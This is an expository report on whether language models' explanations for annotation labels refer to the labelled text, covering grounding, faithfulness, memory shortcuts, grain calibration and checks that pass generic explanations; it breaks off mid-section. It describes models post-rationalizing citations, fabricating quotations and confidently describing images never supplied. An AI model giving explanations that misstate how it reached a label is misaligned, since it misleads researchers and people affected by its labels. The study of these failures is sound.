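# When language models label text and their explanations do not refer to it

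## What it means for an explanation to be grounded in the text

Annotation means assigning a label, score or code to a piece of text under stated rules. Researchers annotate speeches by topic and interviews by theme, platforms annotate comments for hate speech, and examiners grade essays. The codebook contains the written rules, which define each label and when it applies. Until recently, people did almost all of this work by hand. Large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can now do it in bulk, and many users ask the model to explain each label. The explanation is the reason the model writes for its label, which papers also call a rationale or a justification.

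An explanation is grounded when it points to something that is actually in the labelled text and supports the label. Readers tend to take a model's explanation as a sign that the label is based on the text, and sometimes they are right to. But some explanations only restate the codebook, and others quote words that the text does not contain or rely on information from outside it.

### How a model labels a text

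*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through a typical case from educational research. Students tell a scripted chatbot what they want to achieve in the coming week, and a language model scores how specific each goal is, from 0 to 2. The model's prompt contains standing instructions, which give the task and the scoring rules, followed by the conversation. The model returns a score and a text field headed "reasoning".

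*CALICO* (2026) describes a tool that automatically builds the prompt from the codebook's labels, definitions, examples and output constraints. If the codebook includes a "No label" answer, the tool also adds guidance on that answer. "No label" and "cannot determine" are abstention options, which the model can use when the text is not enough to decide the label.

The model may write the label first or last, and Fang and colleagues show both. In their free-form example the model goes through a student's goal point by point and ends with a score of 1. In their example with fixed fields the score comes first and the reasoning follows. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the difference in symbols. With x for the text, y for the label, e for the explanation and "~" for "is drawn from", the two orders are:

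- label first: y ~ p(y | x), then e ~ p(e | x, y)
- label last: e ~ p(e | x), then y ~ p(y | x, e)

A model's written explanation can shape its label only if the model writes the explanation first, and even then it may not.

Asking for an explanation can also change the labels. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) compared 16 prompt designs per task over 362,928 annotations by three models that are now old. Requests for explanations made the models follow the prompt's instructions better and shifted the distribution of labels. According to *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), putting the justification before or after the label in a prompt's worked examples can also make a difference, probably because models give more weight to whatever comes last.

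Explanations come in two main forms. An extractive explanation is a selection of words or passages from the text. A free-text explanation is ordinary prose and, as Sun points out, may contain information from beyond the input. A model that copies correctly cannot cite words that are absent, but an extractive explanation is uninformative if it includes most of the text. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four small open models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and then pick out the words that justified the answer. Without a limit on length, the models returned 80% of the words in the review, while people had marked about 30%.

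### Five questions about an explanation

Five questions about an explanation are easy to confuse, but each needs a separate answer and a different kind of checking.

1. Specificity: does the explanation mention anything particular to this text? A reader can tell by comparing the two.
2. Existence: do the words it quotes occur in the text? A program can settle this with a verbatim match, a search for the quoted string, either exactly or after stated normalisation such as ignoring capitals and line breaks.
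3. Support: does the passage, if read correctly, give reason for the label? Somebody has to read both, either a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades or checks text.
4. Correctness: is the label right under the codebook? Researchers usually compare it with labels from experts, which leaves open whether the label is a valid measure of anything.
5. Faithfulness: did the stated reason produce the label? A faithful explanation names what actually led the model there, and finding out takes experiments on the model, since the wording can be identical either way.

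An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had four models label short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, for instance that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. With one shortened prompt for the label "serious", 76% of the explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed the example sentence in the prompt instead of the sentence the model was supposed to label. The researchers attributed this to the prompt's formatting, and the other three models did not do it. These explanations did refer to a particular sentence, but it was the wrong one.

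The same study includes cases in which the text contains a relevant word but does not support the label. Models labelled the speaker a parent because the word "mom" appeared, even when the sentence was about someone else. The researchers had to tighten their codebook to address a similar problem, since "This is a vegetarian restaurant" contains the word "vegetarian" but does not show what the speaker eats.

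An explanation can also cite relevant details from the text and still come with a wrong label. In one conversation that Fang and colleagues examined, the model gave a student's goal the top score of 2, citing the student's intention to start right after class and read a quarter of the readings. These details are reasons to call the goal fairly specific, but the expert score was 1. The model had described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", and so had counted measurability and actionability, which were not part of the codebook's criteria for this score.

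Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to judge from a model's output. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, study systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. Suppose a model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says exactly that. The citation is correct, but the model may have already known the answer and attached the document afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output would look the same either way. If the model cited a document about Berlin's nightlife instead, the citation would fail on support as well. They note that earlier papers often used "faithful" to mean only that the source supports the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a small model and found that roughly one citation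 in seven on Wikipedia-based questions was unfaithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a plausible reason does not identify where a decision came from.

### One comment, five explanations

Suppose a codebook defines "personal attack" as a comment that insults an identifiable person, and excludes criticism of decisions or services. A reader of a local news site writes: "Library shut on Mondays again. Councillor Hale is a liar and a coward, and the new bus timetable is a joke." The model correctly labels this comment a "personal attack". Here are five explanations it might give.

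| Kind | Explanation | Particular to this text? | Quotation exists? | Supports the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The comment calls Councillor Hale "a liar and a coward", which insults an identifiable person. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generic | The comment insults an identifiable person and goes beyond criticism of decisions or services. | No | No quotation | Points to no passage |
| Fabricated quotation | The comment calls Hale "a corrupt little crook", which insults an identifiable person. | Yes, the name | No | It would, if it existed |
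| Real but irrelevant quotation | The comment contains the insult "the new bus timetable is a joke". | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside knowledge | Hale is at the centre of a bitter local dispute, and people who write about Hale are usually abusive. | Yes, the name | No quotation | No |

All five accompany the same correct label, so a check of the model's accuracy would not tell them apart.

The generic explanation only restates the codebook definition, so it is as true of every other comment that deserves the label as it is of this one. In the rubric for grading explanations in *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), it counts as a "commentary", which needs only a choice and a reason for it. A "justification" must also contain evidence.

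A fabricated quotation, one whose words do not occur in the source, looks like a justification. Someone who checks only whether the quoted words would justify the label will accept it, and has to search the comment to catch the fabrication. In the bus timetable example, the quoted words do occur in the comment, so a string search finds them, but a person has to read them to notice that they insult a timetable and so do not justify the label.

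The explanation from outside knowledge may even be accurate about Hale, but the codebook concerns what the comment contains. A label is a memory shortcut when the model takes it from what it already knows about a person or thing, with no support in the text. Here the text does support the label, so the label is still valid and only the explanation fails. If the model did rely on Hale's reputation, this could also be the one faithful explanation of the five, since an explanation can be grounded or faithful without being both.

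### A formal reading of "generic"

The idea of a generic explanation has a simple expression in information theory. The reading that follows is this report's own gloss and not a published measure. An explanation e is generic when, once the label y is known, it carries no further information about the text x:

I(e; x | y) = 0

The left-hand side is conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning e reduces uncertainty about x for someone who already knows y. It is zero when p(e | x, y) = p(e | y), meaning the model would be equally likely to write that explanation for any other text with the same label.

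Suppose a reader has to work out which of eight comments an explanation refers to. All eight are labelled "personal attack" and are equally likely. A generic explanation fits all of them, so it gives the reader no information. "The comment insults a councillor" might fit four, which gives one bit. "A liar and a coward" fits only one, which gives three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3.

The measure captures only specificity. The line about the bus timetable also picks out a single comment, so it scores three bits even though it gives no reason for the label. The measure can therefore be used to identify generic explanations, which score zero, but not to confirm that a high-scoring explanation is grounded.

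An older measure, from *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), looks similar but rewards nearly the opposite. It is meant to penalise "vacuous" rationales, which merely join the input to the label. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", a vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The score estimates how much a rationale adds in favour of the label beyond such a sentence, and background knowledge counts as an addition. That suits commonsense questions, where the reader wants to learn why the answer is right, but it suits annotation poorly. A quotation from the comment is already part of the input, so in principle it adds nothing, while gossip about Hale could score well.

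A fluent model can produce a generic explanation simply by generating likely continuations of its prompt. When it starts the explanation, the prompt already contains the definition of "personal attack" and, if the label comes first, the label too. Restating the definition is then a likely continuation almost regardless of what the comment contains. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this account, in which explanations became long and similar in style and expression across samples when the prompt included written criteria for each label. An instruction can make specific explanations more likely. One of the prompts from Fang and colleagues tells the model to refer directly to aspects of the student's goal, though such an instruction doesn't guarantee that it will.

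An explanation can also read well when the label is wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) prompts models to defend an answer as plausible "no matter what", and then to argue just as firmly that it is implausible.

Vivid detail is also weak evidence that an explanation is grounded. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, including car licence plates. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, and treating answers that do not meaningfully change as ungrounded. Applied to text, this is close to a test of whether the explanation depends on x.

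### Kinds of support

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that treating support as either present or absent is too blunt. They gave four commercial systems a short report on a fictional company, Acme, and asked for its quarterly revenue. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million, another quoted it with some surrounding words, a third rounded it, and the fourth paraphrased, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing. A yes-or-no check would pass all four. Sarkar and colleagues propose sorting such answers by their relation to the source, as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or support that holds only under extra assumptions. Even inferring "an animal sat on the mat" from "The cat sat on the mat" requires the premise that cats are animals.

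Explanations of the comment about Hale span the same range. "A liar and a coward" is a quotation, and "accuses Hale of dishonesty" is a paraphrase. The claim that the writer is angry with the whole council is an inference with weaker support. Even the grounded explanation assumes that Hale is identifiable, as the codebook requires, since the comment gives only a title and a surname. Most people would accept that assumption about a councillor, but a strict checker could still mark it as unsupported.

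Questions that no single passage can answer are probably more common in annotation than in factual lookup. Sarkar and colleagues contrast the revenue question with one of these, "Is Acme doing well?", which also requires deciding what counts as doing well. Many labels are like the second question. An essay's grade, for example, depends on the whole essay, so one well-chosen quotation supports it only in part.

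Their paper proposes that researchers develop and test such a taxonomy, but it does not report a test. They concede that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated assumption, so the category of assumption-dependent support could become too broad to be useful. It is also unknown whether trained annotators could reliably tell the categories apart. For now, any count of "unsupported" explanations depends partly on how many unstated assumptions the checker allowed.

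## Why a label needs support in the text it describes

Whether a label needs support in the text depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A letter-writer's party membership is a fact about the person, so a researcher can look it up in a membership register. But to label the letter as expressing support for the party, the researcher has to find that support in the letter. The questions in codebooks for content analysis, the systematic coding of documents, are mostly about the document.

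Measurement theory, which studies how scores relate to the concepts they stand for, explains what goes wrong when an annotator bases a label on something other than the text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) summarises a standard account by the political scientists Adcock and Collier. A researcher starts with a loose concept such as hostility, defines it precisely ("insults an identifiable person"), turns the definition into a scoring procedure and obtains scores. The scores are valid if they reflect the precise definition. Random errors, which change when somebody repeats the procedure, reduce reliability, while systematic errors reduce validity. If the definition concerns the document, a label taken from outside it measures something else, even if the label is true.

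### True but unsupported labels

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call this requirement evidential validity, meaning that a label is valid if and only if the text supports it. They separate validity from factual truth, so a label can be valid or invalid and also true or false, which gives four combinations. Suppose the codebook asks for the occupation stated or implied in the text, and the person in the text has the same name as a famous film actor. The plumber and the choir in the examples below come from their test texts, and the other details are illustrations.

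| | True of the famous actor | Not true of the famous actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | The text mentions a new leading role in a film. The label "actor" is valid and accurate. | The text describes a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. The label "plumber" is valid, though it clashes with what people know about the actor. |
| **Not supported by the text** | The text mentions only that the person has joined a community choir. The label "actor" is invalid but true: a memory shortcut. | The text is again the one about the choir. The label "teacher" is invalid and false. |

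For the choir text, the only valid answer is "cannot determine". The plumber text may contain a mistake or be about someone else with the same name, but the annotator should still follow it.

The usual checks can miss an unsupported label when it is true of a famous person with the name in the text. A researcher who compares labels with an encyclopaedia will reject "teacher" for a famous actor but accept "actor", even if the text supports neither. In Wang and Song's tests, 98.6% of one model's unsupported labels were true of the famous namesake. Human coders may also recognise the name and supply the missing information from memory unless their instructions forbid it. Checking a random sample of a corpus may not reveal the problem either, because it rarely contains many short, uninformative texts about celebrities.

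These errors matter because they affect only people whom the model recognises. In a dataset of short profiles, famous people would seem to disclose their occupations more often than unknown people who had written just as much about theirs, so a comparison between the two groups would partly measure fame.

Wang and Song's definition is easy to apply here because the choir text contains nothing about work. The definition does not specify how much a coder may infer when the text contains some evidence, which is usually the case with labels such as "hostile" or "ambitious".

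### What agreement with human coders shows

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, June 2026) examines these harder labels, theoretical constructs that a reader has to infer from a text using a theory. A model may give the same labels as human coders because it responds to words that usually accompany the construct and doesn't check the conditions that define it. Pita concludes that agreement with human coders shows that a model is reliable, but not that its labels are valid.

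One of Pita's examples is a study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. The two sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Pita thinks both ChatGPT and the raters wrongly treated negative wording as rejection. He concedes that this was a single study and that it tested prediction rather than coding.

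Another example comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, loyalty and authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate question about each type, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had labelled "authority". When other researchers showed it all the types at once, it used the label too often, and only 13% to 19% of the comments it picked were correct. A model that underuses a label with one wording of the question and overuses it with another is probably not applying a stable definition. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the example shows that this can happen but not how common it is today.

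Pita separates reliability from validity too sharply. In the framework that Chehbouni and colleagues use, agreement with an established measure of the same thing counts as convergent validity, one of seven kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. But this evidence is only as good as the human labels, and Chehbouni and colleagues report that researchers who collect human judgements of generated text often define their criteria vaguely or inconsistently. Agreement with human labels is therefore some evidence of validity, but it cannot reveal an error that the model and the coders share.

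According to Pita, three "opacities" can hide how a model got from a text to a label:

- **Definitional opacity:** the prompt contains only the construct's name, such as "care", so the model fills in whatever it associates with the word.
- **Inferential opacity:** the prompt lists the construct's components, but the output does not show which passage supports the judgement on each one.
- **Compositional opacity:** the output gives a judgement and a passage for each component, but nobody has stated how these combine into the final label.

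A label's components have to be specified before a model can cite evidence for them. A generic explanation does not remove inferential opacity, because it points to no passage that would show how the model inferred the label from the text.

### Grain calibration, worked on one sentence

Pita's remedy is grain calibration, where "grain" means how finely the researcher splits the construct. The researcher splits it into the components that the theory requires and turns each component into yes-or-no questions, called clauses. The model answers each clause separately and quotes the words that justify its answer, and a stated rule combines the answers. Clauses that are too coarse still hide an inference that the model cannot make reliably, while clauses that are too fine no longer correspond to anything in the theory.

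Pita uses care as his example. An invented sentence illustrates it: "They left that old dog chained in the snow all night, and it was cruel."

| Component | Question for the model | Answer | Words that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the text mention suffering or vulnerability? | Yes | "chained in the snow all night" |
| Distinction | Is the welfare of a being that can suffer at stake, and not just somebody's bad mood? | Yes | "that old dog" |
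| Appraisal | Does the writer judge the suffering? | Yes | "it was cruel" |

A simple rule that requires three yeses gives the sentence the label "care". If the sentence ended "and a vet treated it for frostbite", it would still mention the suffering and the dog, but the writer would no longer be judging anything. The third answer would then be no, so the label would not apply. A model that responds mainly to words about suffering might label both versions "care".

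The June paper proposes a more flexible rule for labels of this kind, a logistic regression fitted to human labels. With d, s and a equal to 1 for a yes on detection, distinction and appraisal, and 0 for a no, it has the form:

P(care) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂s + b₃a))

The researcher compares the fitted weights with the theory. If b₃ is close to zero, the judgement of suffering hardly affects the label, although the theory makes it essential. The researcher then rewrites the clause or the split and refits the rule, repeating until the theory can justify every weight.

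Readers can now inspect the final step, but not how the model reached each answer. The model could still base its answer to the appraisal question on the word "cruel" and pick the quotation afterwards. The weights are also fitted to human labels, so if the coders reacted to vocabulary too, the rule would give more weight to answers that depend on vocabulary.

### The test on "authority"

The June paper proposes the method but contains no original data. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, July 2026) tests the method on authority, not care. The texts are 748 Reddit comments from an English dataset, translated into European Portuguese. Human coders gave half of them the label "authority". The main model is AMALIA, a small, publicly funded model that Portugal released on 1 July 2026, and two larger open models serve as comparisons.

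Each model labelled the comments in two ways. In the first, it received the whole codebook and gave a single answer. In the second, it judged each clause separately, and a fixed rule combined the answers. The rule assigns the label if the text mentions an authority and either takes a stance on obedience or judges the authority's conduct or legitimacy. It also assigns the label to any text that takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values.

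Pita scored both versions against the human labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. He calls the difference between the two scores the recovery gap. Before the main run, he decided to count a gap of 0.10 or more as open.

| Model (language of instructions) | F1, single answer | F1, clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
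|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (English) | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (English) | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| AMALIA-9B (Portuguese) | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |

On single answers, AMALIA scores within six points of much larger models, but the theory's own components reproduce only about half of its score. On the 448 comments Pita had reserved for the confirmatory test, the gap was 0.358 (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434).

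Pita also looked at 46 comments that AMALIA had labelled "authority" although every human coder had rejected the label. A panel of model judges attributed 36 of these errors to surface features, most often general moral outrage or the mere presence of a powerful person. In 54% of these 46 comments, the judges rated the words AMALIA had quoted as partly grounded at best. Pita calls the 54% figure fragile because it passed his 50% threshold by only two comments.

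Pita thinks a large gap most likely means that the model reaches its single answers by shortcuts. For AMALIA, a simpler explanation fits about as well, which is that the model is bad at judging the clauses. It found an authority or social order in only 17.9% of the comments, although half of them had the label. A model that fails such a basic question will do badly on the clauses however it reaches its single answers, and Pita says that the clauses may be too fine for a model of this size. He also notes that a small gap shows that a model can reach the label through the theory's components, but not that it does so when it answers in one step. The evidence for the method is promising so far, but it comes from the method's own author and covers only one construct.

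### Errors that follow the interviewee

Shortcuts do more damage when they cause systematic errors, because random errors tend to average out in a large sample. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found systematic errors in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*. They used 2,407 interviews in Bangladesh with Rohingya refugees and local residents about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them. The researchers gave 19 of the codes to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and two versions of Llama 2, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code. The prompts also had the models write an interpretation of each answer before labelling it.

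The models assigned most codes too often, and overused some codes much more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as frequent as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as frequent in ChatGPT's.

Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors were related to the interviewees' refugee status, sex, education, income and other characteristics. For many codes, they were. The relationship was very strong for ChatGPT's errors on secular aspirations but absent for its errors on religious aspirations. For comparison, the researchers also tested iQual, a set of small classifiers they had trained on the sociologists' codes. Its errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes.

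This can change a finding, as it did with the code for low educational ambition. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low ambition significantly more often than local residents. With ChatGPT's labels, local residents expressed it more often, but the difference was not significant. ChatGPT's labels also made parents look significantly more likely to have low ambitions for sons, a pattern absent from the sociologists' coding.

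These were 2023 models, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the error sizes are out of date. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), also covers Llama 3 and is slightly more cautious in its advice, saying that training a small classifier on expert codes "may be preferable", where the 2023 abstract said "probably preferable". The researchers suspect the errors arise because the models know too little about these communities, but they did not test this.

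The models explained every label, but the labels were still biased. The researchers found the bias by comparing the labels with expert codes across groups of interviewees, a comparison nobody could make by reading one explanation at a time.

### The case for a human-coded sample

This suggests a simpler policy than Pita's, in which researchers have people code a random sample, measure the model's errors on it, and treat explanations as optional. Researchers have long used human coders' labels without a written reason for each one, so it may seem odd to require reasons from a model that performs as well.

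Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the best recent evidence that models label text as well as people do. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and thirteen models then applied the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the humans, and a clearer codebook increased agreement among models and humans alike. The researchers infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a human label should not automatically override a model's. They recommend coding a small random sample by hand to improve the codebook, checking the candidate models, and then sending people the texts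 on which the models disagree.

Their result would look the same if humans and models relied on the same surface cues, so it does not answer Pita. But for many purposes it may not need to. Nakamura and colleagues point to a family of statistical methods that correct estimates based on model labels, and the basic idea is simple:

corrected rate = model's rate in the whole corpus − (model's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

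Suppose a model finds low ambition in 9% of interviews with refugees and 12% of interviews with local residents. Experts then code a random sample from each group, and comparing their codes with the model's labels shows that the model overcounts by 1 percentage point for refugees and 6 points for local residents. The corrected rates are 8% and 6%, so the finding reverses. The correction works whatever caused the errors, as long as the samples are random and the expert codes are the right standard.

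Establishing a small difference requires coding many interviews. If the model and the experts disagree on 10% of interviews, samples of 150 per group leave a margin of about 7 points either way on the difference between the groups, far too wide to establish a difference of 2 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,900 coded interviews per group.

The choice of error measure also matters, because opposite errors can cancel out in an overall estimate. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had Zephyr, a small open model from 2023, label 500 tweets. Human labelers had marked 43% of them as hate speech. Zephyr's estimate was also exactly 43%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, about 68 errors in each direction. If the same error rates held in a corpus with 10% hate speech, Zephyr would report about 28%. Researchers therefore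 need both error rates, and a fresh sample when they move to a new corpus.

A good human-coded sample is usually enough to estimate the share of a corpus that has some property, a trend, or a difference between groups, and explanations add little to the estimate. If the corpus contains short texts about well-known people, the sample should include plenty of those texts, and the coders should not see the names. A label that states a fact about the author should be checked against an outside record. Pita cites a study by Törnberg in which GPT-4 identified political affiliation with 93% accuracy, partly from oblique cues such as Bible quotations, which were legitimate evidence for that purpose.

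Textual support matters more when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about a construct as a theory defines it, because comparing the model's labels with human coders' labels on a sample cannot reveal a wrong cue that both rely on. It matters most when a label has consequences for one person. A student who gets a low grade on an essay cannot tell from the model's 95% accuracy whether the grade is right, because the essay could be among the other 5%. A cited passage and a stated rule at least give the student something to check and dispute.

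## How often explanations refer to the text

A student can dispute an explanation's use of a passage only if the explanation cites one. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of explanations that mention something specific to the text being labeled. A search of the literature to December 2026 found no such figure for content moderation, stance detection (deciding whether a post is for or against something), interview coding or the rating of responses, though one may exist. The nearest published figures measure other things, and none can safely be used to estimate a general rate.

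### What researchers have counted in text labelling

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) comes closest to measuring how often explanations refer to the text. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, explained the labels it gave to about 102,000 film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Patil trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for each label, and used it to find the five words or two-word phrases in each text that most strongly supported the label. A program then searched the explanation for these words and phrases.

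When the model's label was right, the average explanation contained 28% of these words for film reviews and 52% to 54% for the other texts. When the label was wrong, the share fell to 19% to 21% for reviews, 29% to 30% for descriptions and 41% to 47% for news. Explanations of wrong labels also contained more of the words that counted against the label.

These are shares of words, not of explanations. For film reviews, 28% of five words is an average of 1.4 words per explanation. Nearly every explanation could mention one or two of the words, or about a quarter could mention all five and the rest none. The search also misses paraphrases, and it can count a restated label as a reference to the text. For example, one category for the short descriptions is "Film", so if a description contains the word "film", an explanation that says only that the text describes a film will match it.

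*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined which words dominate models' explanations in content moderation. Each of its 300 social media posts contains one of three slurs, and the models decided whether the writer was using the slur as an insult or in the reclaimed sense, to express pride or solidarity within the group. One version of the prompt gave only the task, and the other added definitions. When the prompt included definitions, the explanations were full of words from them, such as "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, went from absent to the most characteristic word in explanations of "derogatory" labels for one of the slurs. Without the definitions, the explanations referred to features of the posts, such as emoji, hashtags and colloquial usage.

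That fits the idea that a restated codebook is just a likely continuation of a prompt that contains the codebook. But Chance and Chang weighted words across pooled explanations from five systems. They did not count explanations, and one explanation can both restate a definition and mention an emoji. The definitions also moved the labels of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to those of annotators from the affected communities, while the labels of Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. So more generic wording did not consistently come with worse labels, at least in these older models.

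*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted references to the codebook, not to the text being labelled. An explanation can cite the right rule without saying anything about the text. The researchers gave models the 177 rules in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and asked for a short justification with supporting excerpts from the policy. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%.

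Other studies come near the question without settling it:

- *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) has the model extract words from the post that led to its answer. The instruction builds the reference in, so the result cannot show how often models refer to posts unprompted.
- *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) examines explanations for labels that describe the grammar of languages. It reports that they overwhelmingly cite evidence from the prompt "or no evidence at all", which puts the two cases that matter here into one category.
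- *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) had people score 300 explanations of which laws apply to a case. The use of specific case details was one consideration in an overall quality score.
- In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators of interview codes noticed that strong justifications sometimes masked weak codes or brought in assumptions without full grounding in the data.

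A human baseline would also help, since people write generic reasons too. In *BriefMe* (2025), a study of legal writing, some people who rated arguments gave generic justifications unrelated to specific points in the input. The researchers suspected that raters might be using AI tools, so this is not clear evidence about people.

### Explanations of 260 equipment incidents

A direct count exists for a different task. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) had language models explain alarms from simulated industrial equipment, a tank and a heated vessel. When a reading departs from its expected value, conventional detectors decide whether the process changed, the instrument is failing or the data was corrupted on the way, or they return "undetermined". The language model receives this decision with the evidence for it and writes an explanation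 for the operator, but cannot change the decision.

A program checks each explanation against six rules before the operator sees it:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in it occurs in the facts supplied, allowing for rounding.
4. The follow-up check it recommends is one of those permitted for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
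6. It has at most 80 words.

If an explanation fails any rule, the operator gets a standard template instead. Klymenko ran 260 incidents through four models, each small enough to run on a single graphics card. One of the models ran in two software frameworks, which brought the total to 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed. The other four failed because one model left off a closing brace. No explanation contained an invented number.

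| Model | Passed the rules | Quoted a measurement (of those that passed) | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 260 of 260 | 13.8% | 11 words |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B (Spring AI) | 260 of 260 | 15.0% | 14 words |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B (LangChain4j) | 260 of 260 | 15.4% | 14 words |
| Mistral, 7B | 256 of 260 | 44.9% | 27 words |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 260 of 260 | 64.6% | 30 words |

A typical explanation from the smallest model reads, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process." This explanation would fit any incident with that cause. The largest model wrote, for example, that the vessel temperature had changed by 4.23σ from the baseline, where σ is the channel's normal level of noise. Size does not fully explain how often a model quoted a measurement, since one 7B model did so three times as often as the other. The models that quoted measurements more often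 also wrote more, and none of the six rules required a measurement.

When Klymenko withheld the detectors' decision and asked the models to work out the cause from the same evidence, the largest model, at 32B, was right in 52.3% of incidents and the 3B model in 51.5%. The detectors were right in 90%. When the models were given the decision, every explanation that passed stated the wrong cause in the 26 of 260 incidents where the detectors were wrong.

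Klymenko then read 50 of the explanations that had passed, ten from each row of the table. Forty-six were true to the decision and its evidence, and all four exceptions came from the 7B Qwen model. Llama 3.2 made no unsupported claims, but eight of its ten explanations only restated the definition of the cause.

### Why a check for false claims passes a generic explanation

The rule about numbers shows how this happens. Write N(e) for the numbers in the explanation, N(F) for the numbers in the facts and d for the number of decimals in x. The rule requires that:

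for every x in N(e), there is some a in N(F) with |x − a| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ

If the change in the facts is 4.23σ, an explanation may contain 4.2, because the difference of 0.03 is within the permitted 0.05, but not 4.3, which is off by 0.07. If the explanation contains no numbers, N(e) is empty and the condition holds automatically.

The same is true of any rule of the form "everything the explanation claims must be true of the source". A check that every quotation appears in the source also passes an explanation with no quotations. The generic explanation of the comment about Councillor Hale would pass because everything in it is true. To reject it, a checker also needs a rule requiring at least one reference to the source. Klymenko applies such a test by counting quoted measurements, but only as a statistic, not as a condition for passing.

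Someone who used a check of this kind to choose a model by pass rate alone would pick Llama 3.2 over Mistral, by 260 to 256, although Mistral quoted a measurement more than three times as often. Similarly, a developer who tuned a prompt to reduce rejections could end up with explanations that contain nothing the check could reject.

Requiring a reference is still not enough, because a reference can be real and still not support the claim, like the quotation about the bus timetable. Two of the 7B Qwen explanations described a sensor as stuck for 40 seconds. The facts did include 40 seconds, but as the time between the first alarm and the detectors' decision.

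The percentages are weak evidence about text labelling. An annotator has to find the evidence in ordinary prose and choose the label, whereas here the detectors had already chosen the cause and listed a few relevant lines, which should make evidence easier to cite. But an explanation can be specific without a number, for instance by mentioning an abrupt step in the tank level, and the count would not include it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The models are also small and at least about two years old. The logic of the check still applies to text labelling, as does the warning that two models with almost identical pass rates can differ by a factor of four in how often they cite the evidence.

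### Scoring references in essay feedback

Feedback on essays is closer to annotation, because the source is prose and the feedback often accompanies a score under a rubric. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, score how specific a piece of feedback is by combining two proportions:

- p = the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay
- r = the share of essay sentences that the feedback refers to

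The specificity score is their F1, here the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

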